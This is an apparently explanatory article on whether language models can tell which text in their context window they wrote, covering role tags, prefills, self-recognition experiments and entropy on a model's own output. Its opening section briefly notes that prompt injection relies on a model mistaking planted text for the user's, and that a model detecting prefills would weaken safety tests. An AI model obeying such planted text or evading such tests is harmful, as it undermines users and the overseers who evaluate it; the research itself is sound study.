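# How language models attribute authorship of the text in their context window

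## What does a language model see of who wrote what?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants run on such models, and so do AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. The *context window* is all the text a model can read when it produces its next piece. In a chat, it includes the user's questions, the service operator's instructions, any search or database results, and the model's own earlier replies. Attributing authorship in the context window means telling these sources apart and, most importantly, distinguishing text the model produced from text that came from elsewhere.

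Whether a model can tell who wrote what has practical consequences. An attacker who hides a command in a web page hopes the model will mistake it for the user's. Agents resume work from logs they may not have written. Safety researchers often write the start of a bad answer for a model to see whether it continues the same way, and the test is less informative if the model can tell that it didn't write the start. The question also interests philosophers, because a model has no body to mark the boundary of what belongs to it.

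### From tokens to a reply

Models work on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Developers fix the stock of tokens in advance: gpt-oss-120b, a model that the company OpenAI released for anyone to download, has 201,088 of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token in the stock:

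P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The model computes how likely each token is to come next, given everything so far. A few lines of ordinary code then pick one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris", so the draw almost always picks it. After "My favourite city is", the probability is spread over many cities, so the result can vary. The code adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs of the model.

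A language model has difficulty attributing authorship because each token it generates becomes part of its input at the next step, in the same form as a token that a person typed. Nothing in the generated token records that the model sampled it.

Redoing the whole computation in every round would be wasteful, so the software keeps intermediate results. The model consists of layers (36 of them in gpt-oss-120b), and in every layer each token gets a *key* and a *value*, two lists of numbers. Loosely, the key works like the label on a drawer and the value like its contents. A later token i gets a third list, the query, and the layer compares it with the key of every token j up to and including i. In the standard form the comparison yields weights

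aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists. The layer then passes on Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, a blend of the earlier values in which the best matches count most. The stored keys and values are the *KV cache*. From the dimensions that OpenAI gives for gpt-oss-120b, they come to about 37,000 numbers per token, so a later token can draw on a good deal more about an earlier one than which word it was (though half of the layers look back only 128 tokens).

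The key-value cache contains no record of authorship as such. The keys and values at a given position depend on the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, and on the tokens up to that position. If the model writes a sentence in one run and somebody pastes the same sentence into the same place in another, the two caches will be identical apart from rounding. But the cache also holds what the model computed before the sentence began, including some information about what was likely to follow. If the sentence differs from what was likely, that mismatch is available to the model's computation at later tokens.

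### Role tags

Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a *base model* to predict the next token on a huge body of text, trillions of tokens in the case of gpt-oss. The base model will continue a recipe, a court transcript or a quarrel between strangers, and no speaker in these texts is the model any more than another is. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it to answer as an assistant, and often to reason before it answers and to use tools. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that this stage typically trains the model to produce only the assistant's lines.

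A *post-trained model* still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with openly available models, makes this point throughout. To turn a conversation into a sequence, the software joins the messages (or *turns*) and adds *role tags*, which mark whose turn it is. The tags are a convention that varies between models. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct were built from the same base model, yet Zephyr has a tag for each speaker, while Mistral-7B-Instruct marks only the start and end of the user's message, so whatever comes after the end mark is the assistant's by default.

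Tags also indicate how a model is meant to treat the text that follows. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user tag marks text that comes from outside and needs a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, to trust and continue, and a tool tag marks outside material to use but never to obey. OpenAI trains gpt-oss to settle conflicts between instructions by rank, with system messages at the top, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. However, Ye and colleagues also found that the style of a text can outweigh its tag.

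### One conversation, twice

OpenAI's model card contains an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. A chat screen would show only the question and a friendly answer. The table compares that screen with the stream that the model reads. The example stops at the request to the weather service, so the last two rows continue it with invented weather. The header of the tool result follows *harmony render*, from the documentation of vllm-mlx, a program that runs such models.

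| The stream, in order | The screen |
|---|---|
| An opening marker and the word "system"; then text that gives the model its name, the date and a low setting for reasoning | Nothing |
| An opening marker and "developer"; then an instruction to be friendly and a description of a weather function | Nothing |
| An opening marker and "user"; then the question about the weather in SF | The question |
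| An opening marker, "assistant" and a channel for hidden reasoning; then a note that the weather function is needed | Nothing |
| An opening marker, "assistant" and the function's name as addressee; then the location, San Francisco | Nothing |
| An opening marker, the function's name as sender and "assistant" as addressee; then 14 °C and fog | Nothing |
| An opening marker, "assistant" and a channel for final answers; then a sentence about fog and a jacket | The sentence about fog and a jacket |

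Five of the seven rows never appear on screen. The calling program wrote the first "assistant" label, but the model generated the one on the request to the weather function, along with the rest of that message. OpenAI's sample input ends with the first label because it signals the model to begin a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this label, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

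A label doesn't always name the true source of the text. In Anthropic's API for Claude, a tool result goes in a message whose role is "user", although no user typed it. The sample code in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows this format.

### The caller supplies the past

Chatting with a model does not change its weights, and by default the model carries nothing over from one request to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default. To continue a conversation, the calling program usually sends the whole history again, with the new message at the end. OpenAI can instead keep the history on its own servers, as its *Migrate to the Responses API* explains, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta that deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use. Either way, the model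 works from the history it receives.

An assistant turn may contain words that the model never produced. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and two of its code samples show that the text need not reveal who wrote them. In one, a developer greets Claude and Claude answers "Hello!". In the other, the developer writes the greeting, puts "Hello!" under the assistant's label, and adds another question. The text of this second request would be identical if the developer had copied in Claude's real answer.

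Even when nobody has falsified the record of a conversation, it often differs from what the model wrote. OpenAI instructs developers to remove the hidden reasoning of past assistant turns from gpt-oss conversations. When the person in San Francisco goes on to ask about tomorrow, the model sees its earlier sentence about the fog but not the reasoning that led to it. An OpenAI developer also explained in a Hugging Face discussion that gpt-oss ends a final answer with one marker, which the software replaces with a different one when it sends the answer back to the model. Anthropic, by contrast, asks developers to return Claude's messages unchanged, and requires this for reasoning blocks during tool use.

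A *prefill* is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn, so that it appears to be the model's own. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the history, which the model then continues. In its example, a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the developer supplies "The answer is (" and Claude Opus 4.5 adds "C". Anthropic's interface accepts such unfinished messages only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. Developers can still write the assistant turns that come earlier in the history.

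The wider sense is more useful for questions of authorship, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They insert text in three places: the hidden reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, and a complete earlier turn. They use *prefill awareness* to mean a model's ability to tell this inserted text from assistant text it generated.

The related terms *on-policy* and *off-policy* come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. Text is on-policy for a model if that model generated it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, whether a person, a web page or another model. G. and Lindsey show two models, Llama and Qwen, giving similar-sounding replies to the same question. Llama's reply is on-policy for Llama and off-policy for Qwen, although a human reader might struggle to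 tell which model wrote which reply.

### Three meanings of "I wrote this"

When a model outputs "I wrote this", the claim could be true or false in at least three senses. It might mean that the same weights computed the text, that the assistant character singled out by post-training said it, or only that the text appears under the assistant tag. All three are true of an ordinary reply, so people seldom distinguish them.

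The tag on a piece of text, the weights that computed it and the character speaking can easily fail to match. If a developer types an assistant turn by hand, the text has the assistant tag, but the weights didn't compute it and the character didn't say it. If the calling program leaves out the assistant tag and the model continues the user's message, the weights compute the words, but they belong to the user's part and the assistant said none of them. If a user pastes one of the model's replies into a question, the weights and the character are right but the tag is wrong. Other cases are less clear. When somebody starts a chat with one version of Claude and moves it to the next, the weights change but the tag doesn't, and probably nothing in the token stream settles whether the character is still the same. Much the same is true of a model that talks like a pirate because of a system message.

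Experimenters differ in which of these meanings they use. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) place the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and measure how the model treats it in each. They count the assistant version as the model's own, whoever wrote it, reasoning that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context. Wang and colleagues count a text as the model's own only if the current model produced it in the current interaction. A model that relies entirely on the tag would be right every time by Li and colleagues' definition but would miss every insertion by Wang and colleagues'. The claim that models "can recognise their own text" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the experiment used.

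### What a model has to go on

The role tag is the most obvious cue to who wrote a piece of text, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because the caller controls it. A model that relied on the tag alone would attribute text to whichever author the caller chose.

The style and content of a text are also evidence of who wrote it. A model may have a habitual turn of phrase or a settled preference. Wang and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. If it picks indie games however they phrase the question, and then finds a reply in favour of blockbusters under its own tag, the content is a clue that the tag may be wrong. These clues do not depend on the tag, but anyone who can imitate the model can reproduce them.

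The remaining cue is traces of what the model was about to say, which G. and Lindsey call a cached intention. When a prompt leaves the topic open, a post-trained model has largely narrowed down its topic before the first token of the reply, and a prefill on a different topic conflicts with that choice. The mismatch would remain even if the text were under the correct tag and in flawless style. This cue would be harder for an outsider to forge because it depends on the model's own computation at earlier positions. But if the inserted words are the ones the model would have chosen anyway, there is no mismatch. For the reason given above, the cache is then the same as if the model had written them, so traces can show at most that a text is what the model *would* have said.

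In practice the cues usually agree, so an experiment has to vary them separately. Li and colleagues change only the role and keep the text the same. An experiment could also keep the role tag and rewrite the text in another style, or keep the tag and the style and vary whether the text matches what the model was likely to write.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 assistant turns, of which 90 are genuine and 10 inserted, and asks each time whether the turn is its own. A model that always answers yes scores 90% without detecting anything. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging two rates:

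balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted)

The model that always answers yes now scores ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, as does one that always answers no or answers at random. A model that flags 35% of inserted texts and no genuine ones scores ½ × (35% + 100%) = 67.5%. Wang and colleagues found almost the same score for Claude Opus 4.5 when they tampered with its reasoning, 67.6% with no false alarms.

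The model scored only 67.5% because it missed about two insertions in three, but every text it flagged as not its own was an insertion. A model that flagged 85% of the insertions and also half of its own replies would get the same score, but its flags would be much less reliable.

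## Can a model pick out its own writing from that of others?

Suppose a researcher asks a model to summarise a news article, then pastes the summary into a new conversation and asks the model whether it wrote the text. The summary now appears under the user's tag, and the conversation holds no trace of what the model meant to write, so the only clues are the summary's style and content.

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether dozens of models can recognize their own writing, and accuracy has ranged from no better than guessing to about 90%. Few of the studies directly contradict each other. They differ mainly in how they asked the question and what they counted as the model's own writing.

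### One text or two

In *individual presentation*, the model sees a single text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. In *paired presentation*, it sees two texts, exactly one of which it wrote, and must pick out its own. Models usually do better on pairs.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, assume that a model in effect gives each text a score for how much it resembles its own work. Scores for other authors' texts scatter around 0 and scores for its own texts around some number X, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that picks the higher-scoring text of a pair is right with probability

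Φ(X/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The same assumption extends to single texts, but there the model has no second score for comparison. It needs a cut-off c above which it answers yes, and its balanced accuracy is

½ × [Φ(X − c) + Φ(c)]

Suppose a model scores texts by how much they resemble its own writing, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for other authors' texts and 1 for its own. If it sees one text of each kind and picks the one with the higher score, it is right 76% of the time. If it judges single texts, half of them its own, it can be right at most 69% of the time, by answering yes to scores above 0.5. If it answers yes only to scores above 3, its accuracy is 51% and it seems unable to recognise its own writing, even though the scores are the same.

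Asking a model which of two texts it wrote also has a weakness. The model can use any visible difference between the texts, such as length, to guess which is more like its own writing. Many models also favour whichever answer comes first or last, so experimenters usually show each pair in both orders.

### The first tests

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested both designs on summaries. GPT-4 scored 73.5% without special training, according to *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), but on single summaries every other untrained model was near chance. In the 2024 study, models trained to recognise their own summaries better also came to rate those summaries more highly. Models may favour their own work because they recognise it, but familiarity alone could have the same effect.

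Rudolf Laine and colleagues included a harder test in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), a large set of questions that test models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The model continues a passage of human writing and must later distinguish its own continuation from the human author's. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) reports that several larger models succeeded, but Llama-2-7b-chat, which had succeeded with summaries, did not.

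*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses this test. The model first sees one text by each of two authors, labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2, one of which is the model itself. It then either identifies which entity it is or matches two new texts to the two entities. Matching the texts requires only the ability to tell styles apart, whereas identifying itself requires some knowledge of what its own writing is like. The benchmark credits all humans with 100% because the three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right, but three people is a small sample for that figure.

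Davidson and colleagues based their test on the security questions banks use to check who is calling. They had each of ten models write questions whose answers should let it recognise itself later. One question was to name any entity and give three of its unique attributes. This has no right answer but might bring out a model's habits. All ten models answered the questions, with no hint of what the answers were for. The models then tried to pick out their own answers from sets of two, three or five, in more than 45,000 trials altogether.

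Some models seemed able to pick out their own writing. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, far below chance. Weaker models repeatedly chose stronger models' answers as their own, and the order of preference resembled a public leaderboard. The pattern stayed the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer the model preferred instead of which it had written, so the models were apparently choosing the answer they rated best. A strong model that does this will appear to recognise its own writing, while a weak one will appear to mistake other models' writing for its own.

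Some models scored over 90% on a few questions. The answers to those questions often contained a stock preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting that identified the model that wrote them. Models did no better on questions they had written than on questions written by other models.

### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Nina Panickssery wanted to know whether a model that passes such tests has learned what its own writing is like. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose internals anyone can inspect, with its base model. They used three sets of summaries and similar tasks, plus continuations from Laine's dataset, with about 1,000 texts of each kind.

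Given pairs of texts, the chat model could tell its own from human ones in all four sets, and from other models' texts in three sets. But in three sets its texts were typically 40% to 50% longer than the human ones, and it was using length as a clue. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could barely tell its texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell them from human texts, though mostly less well than before. In the remaining set, based on Wikipedia articles, the human texts were longer than the model's, and trimming improved its score.

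Length may be a legitimate cue for a model to use in recognizing its own writing. The base model also used length, but it attributed the longer text to someone else. The chat model correctly associated longer text with itself, which suggests that it had learned something true about how it writes during post-training.

Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. They counted the model as right if "yes" was more probable after its own text than after the matching human text, so a general reluctance to answer yes could not lower the score.

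| Texts | Chat model | Base model | Chat model without the source text or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Tasks based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The chat model has a modest advantage, though on the Wikipedia tasks it could be due to chance. The last column shows that very short texts alone provide little evidence of who wrote them. When the model can see the BBC article, it can also consider which facts it would have picked.

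*Perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, would have been an easy shortcut. On the continuations, picking the less surprising text would have identified the model's own writing in 99% of pairs, but the model's judgements hardly correlated with perplexity.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the judgement inside the model. In each layer, the model's working state at a token is a long list of numbers, h. They took 290 pairs in which the model had correctly claimed its own text and correctly disowned the human one. Subtracting the average state for the human texts from the average for the model's own gave a direction, v. They removed the part of v that only reflected answer words such as "A", "Yes" or "Me", and scaled it to length 1. This allows two experiments:

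steering: h → h + αv

zeroing out: h → h − (h·v)v

Steering the model at layers 14 to 16 of its 32 layers could make it claim or deny authorship every time, regardless of who had written the text. When asked about a news item on election lawsuits, the unsteered model suggested a journalist as the author, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" When asked whether it or someone else was Optimus Prime, a humanoid robot made by Tesla, the steered model chose itself.

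Zeroing out the direction v cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally uses this direction. Zeroing it out had no effect on unrelated questions with the same answer format. The researchers also tried adding v only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to the answer. The model then tended to identify that text as its own, including when it had to choose between two texts.

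The direction controls whether the model claims a text much better than it tracks whether the model wrote it. On the continuations, a text's activation of v had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the model's probability of claiming it. The texts that activated v most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were rude or technical. So v seems to represent the kind of writing that post-training encourages, combined with a claim of authorship. In the base model, the model's texts also activated v more than human texts did, but the difference had no bearing on the base model's answer.

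### Models that rarely say yes

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognize their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model then judged whether it had written each text in the full set. Since nine in ten texts came from another model, always answering no would be 90% accurate. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

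A model can recognise some of its own writing and still score below 90%. This would happen if it found 80% of its own texts but wrongly claimed 15% of the others. The F1 score is a better measure, combining the share of its own texts that a model finds with the share of its claims that are right. The hypothetical model would have an F1 score of about 51%, while none of the real models reached 30%.

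GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed to have written a text. GPT-5 seems to have held back out of caution. In its written reasoning, it leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". This is reasonable, since GPT-5 had no record of having written anything, but a model with this policy will fail the test no matter how well it can recognize its own style.

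Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten candidates and asked which had written each text. The models could no longer answer no, but they were right only about 10–11% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. At most five of the ten models ever named themselves. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated good prose as a sign of GPT or Claude, and GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a name for a model that didn't exist yet. Every model except GLM, which called itself Claude half the time, knew which family it belonged to, so the bias can't simply come from the models not knowing who they were.

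Barkhordar and Thapa found the same patterns in 2026 when they showed five models single pieces of Python code and asked whether the model had written each one. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 tries, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes to between 58% and 97% of the code. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every set of problems.

Perhaps the models represent the difference internally, but their answers don't reflect it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tested this in three models with about 8 billion weights each. When asked about one text at a time, the models averaged between 39% and 49% correct, but their final-layer states differed depending on who had written the text. The researchers used labelled examples to find the main directions of variation in these states, separately for the model's own texts and for others' texts.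 They assigned each new text to the group whose directions captured more of its state, then edited the state so that the model gave the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88% for the three models.

These figures measure what the researchers could read off the model's states. Their sorting step determines who wrote the text, and the edit only makes the model output the result. The states may also differ without the model having any notion of "mine", because authors differ in style and a model that processes style will probably have different states for different authors. Barkhordar and Thapa used a simple classifier, which has no concept of self and only counts short strings of characters, to separate GPT-5's code from other models'. It was 93% to 96% accurate, even after they had removed comments and renamed variables.

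G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models become more confident about what comes next when the preceding text is their own, even when they aren't asked who wrote it. So a model that answers a question about authorship incorrectly may still respond differently to its own text.

### Length, polish and quality

A high score on pairs can be as misleading as a low score on single texts. In Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, GPT-5 picked out its own code in 81.9% of pairs with code by Grok 4 Fast. But GPT-5 wrote longer programs and always included a docstring (a note explaining what the code does), which Grok usually left out. A rule that always chose the longer program scored 97.5%.

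Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified its own code 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose code was usually shorter, and 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, whose code was usually longer. Across 14 such pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed the notes and comments and gave the variables neutral names, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%.

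A score far below 50% also shows that a model can tell two styles apart, but is matching them to the wrong names, because guessing wouldn't make it wrong so consistently. Barkhordar and Thapa told GPT-5.3-Codex that one of two programs was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Claude's. It was right 7.8% of the time. It kept choosing the program with a docstring, a cue that would have worked well for identifying Claude Haiku 4.5 but usually gave the wrong answer for Opus 4.6.

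St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to separate such clues from real recognition. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code, and compared the results with Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Models recognised their own text best when the other author's rating was much lower than theirs, and did worse than chance when it was much higher. When models were shown pairs of texts, how often a model rated its own text as better accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in its recognition score, depending on the kind of text. Davidson and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier.

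To adjust for quality, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognize its own writing against an author with the same Elo rating. On pairs of texts, 21 of 23 model configurations had estimates above 50%, 17 of them clearly. Some recognition therefore seems to remain after this adjustment, but an Elo rating describes a model's answers in general, and one text can still be better than another by an equally rated author.

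Median accuracy fell when the texts appeared in assistant turns instead of the user's message. The assistant tag could not help distinguish the authors in this test because both authors' texts appeared under it. For single texts under the assistant tag, every estimate at equal ratings was within five points of chance.

Models can learn to recognize their own writing better. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models on a few hundred examples of their own and other models' texts. Training on one format generally improved recognition in the others, and it also made the models prefer their own text more often. A developer could therefore train this ability into a model, deliberately or by accident, even though models without such training do poorly.

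### "Me" or "a model like me"

By late 2026 the strongest models had become very good at the closely related task of identifying which company's model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked five models who had written each one, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A year earlier, the models in *Know Thyself?* had performed near chance even with a list of candidates, though they had to name the exact model.

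Newer models still cannot reliably name the exact model that wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 got one right out of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. Both usually named an older model from the same company. This makes sense if models learn about other writers mainly from their training data, which can contain plenty of text by last year's models but hardly any by the model being trained. A model's own style may therefore be among those it has read least about.

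Desai and colleagues asked models which model wrote a text, but never asked whether they had written it themselves. Nothing in their results suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 uses a different method to identify Claude texts than Gemini texts. Similar writing styles can also mislead models. The three best models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, which would explain the similarity.

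A model can score higher on its own texts without recognising them, simply by guessing its own name more often. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Claude correctly labelled 79.1% of its own political analyses, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. To tell whether Claude recognised its own writing, one would also need to know how often it wrongly answered "Claude".

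*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) gives the best indication of what "me" might refer to in these judgements. G. showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct single-sentence summaries of news articles, about 30 from each source, and measured the probability of the answer "Me". It was 0.85 to 0.88 for the model's own summaries and near zero for human ones. It was about as high for summaries by the model's base model, so the model did not distinguish its own writing from that of a model with different weights.

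G. also had the chat model write summaries in character. When it later judged them without the instruction to play a character, it identified its librarian summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89, but its pirate summaries with a probability of only 0.05. When the instruction was kept for the judging, the model mostly identified that character's summaries as its own, with an average probability of 0.78.

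Llama's answers therefore follow the "character" meaning of "I wrote this" much more closely than the "weights" meaning. G. calls this "Assistant-recognition". For Llama, "I wrote this" means something like "this is how I would have put it", which can be true of a text that somebody else wrote. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that, in the smaller Llama model, the texts that most activated the authorship direction were the ones that sounded most like a helpful assistant. Both studies used Llama models, so other models may judge differently, and G. had only a few dozen texts of each kind.

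## Does a model behave differently when the text before it is its own?

The tests so far all ask a model about authorship and score its answer. Researchers can also examine a model's next-token probabilities to see whether it treats its own text differently even when nobody asks.

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If all four are equally likely, it is about 1.39 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*,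 call the average version of this number the branching factor.

G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's own chat text and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, or about 1.02 effective options against nearly 6. But the two sets of text also differ in format and kind, and a tidy explanation in a chat may be easier to predict than a web page, whoever wrote it.

They also had five models converse with a small Qwen model that played the user. All five had lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's. Here too, the assistant's turns differ from the user's in both author and tag.

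### Five models read the same answers

A better test keeps the questions and format the same. G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Each model then read all five sets of answers under the assistant tag. Every model's average entropy was lowest when it read its own answers.

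The effect depends on the match between the model reading the text and the model that wrote it. If Llama's answers were simply the most predictable, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on them, but not all did.

Llama also read the answers in a user's turn and with no chat formatting. In all three formats, its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap between these and the other answers was largest in the assistant's turn. On the same texts, Llama's base model had nearly the same entropy for the post-trained Llama's answers as for answers from other sources. Post-training must therefore have changed how Llama responds to its own answers.

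However, the base model had not written any of these texts, so the control can't show whether a base model responds differently to its own text. G. and Lindsey made that comparison with the base version of another model, OLMo-3, and found essentially no difference.

Indirect evidence also suggests that base models do not automatically become confident when they read their own output. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with up to 72 billion parameters (learned weights) continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The entropy (uncertainty) of the models' next-token predictions rose as their output grew longer. The paper's explanation is that a model occasionally picks an odd token, which makes its next predictions less certain and further odd tokens more likely. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowered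 the entropy.

### Size and training

The effect grows with model size. G. and Lindsey compared two or three post-trained models in each of four size classes. Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own answers as on other models' answers, or slightly more. Models with about 70 billion had 0.1 to 0.4 nats less entropy on their own answers, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% to 50% more effective options at each step on another model's answers.

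Even the largest of these models are much less capable than the best current ones. The classes also contain different model families, so size may not explain the whole trend.

OLMo-3's developers released the 32-billion-parameter model at several stages of training, which allows a closer look at how training affects it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example replies. *Direct preference optimisation* then uses pairs of replies to make the better one in each pair more probable. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check.

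| OLMo-3 after this stage | Entropy on its own text under the assistant tag | Entropy on its own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | About the same as on other models' text | About the same as on other models' text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Preference optimisation | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

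The effect depends on the assistant tag after supervised fine-tuning, but no longer does after preference optimisation. General familiarity with its own wording can't fully explain the effect in the fine-tuned model, because that wording raised the model's entropy relative to other text when the tag was missing. But the model may have learned to predict that wording only in the assistant's turn, which is usually the only part that post-training trains it to write.

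G. and Lindsey were surprised that the effect appeared so early. The first two training stages use text the model didn't generate, so a model evidently doesn't need training on its own output to respond differently to that output. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on a consistent style of reply makes the model more confident in assistant turns. It then produces fewer surprising tokens, which could make it more confident still.

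The contribution of each stage may vary between models, so other models may not follow OLMo-3's sequence. Yang and colleagues measured the confidence of an earlier model, OLMo-2, as it wrote stories, using the branching factor, which falls as confidence rises. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and preference optimisation by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and preference optimisation by 25.6%. This evidence is indirect, because the figures describe confidence in general, which can increase without any gap between a model's own text and other text.

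### The same model in character

An entropy difference between two models might come from their weights or from the character each one plays. G. and Lindsey gave all five models the same character, telling them to write and read as pirates in one test and as scientists in another. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text.

The next experiment kept the weights the same and changed the character. Llama wrote answers as eight characters, including the default assistant, and then read them as each of those characters. Its entropy was lower when it read an answer as the character that had written it, and lowest when that character was the default assistant. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

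So entropy still differs between models that share a character and between characters that share weights. Low entropy doesn't exactly match either the "weights" or the "character" meaning of "I wrote this."

In G.'s later experiments, entropy was also related to what Llama claimed to have written. For each of 22 characters, G. took the default assistant's entropy on that character's summaries and subtracted the character's own entropy on them. The default assistant claimed to have written the summaries less often when this gap was larger (correlation −0.81).

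A model can also adapt to another voice quite quickly. G. had Llama play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answer a question about looking at the stars in each role. Llama then read each answer with only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the text was on average two to three times as surprising to the model as it was with the original role instruction. By token 80 the gap had narrowed. An unfamiliar voice may therefore be easiest to detect near the start of a text.

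### How surprise affects confidence

The *surprise* of a token is S = −log P(w), where P(w) is the probability the model gave token w before it appeared. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6 nats. Entropy instead measures how uncertain the model was before the token appeared.

When a model samples from its own probabilities P, the average surprise equals the entropy. Suppose instead that another author chooses the token, with probabilities Q. The model's average surprise is then

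−Σᵥ qᵥ log pᵥ = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

where H(Q) is the other author's entropy and D(Q‖P), which is never negative, measures how far the author's probabilities are from the model's. If the author is as uncertain as the model, any disagreement between them makes the author's text more surprising on average than the model's own. A model could therefore respond differently to its own text without having learned anything about its style.

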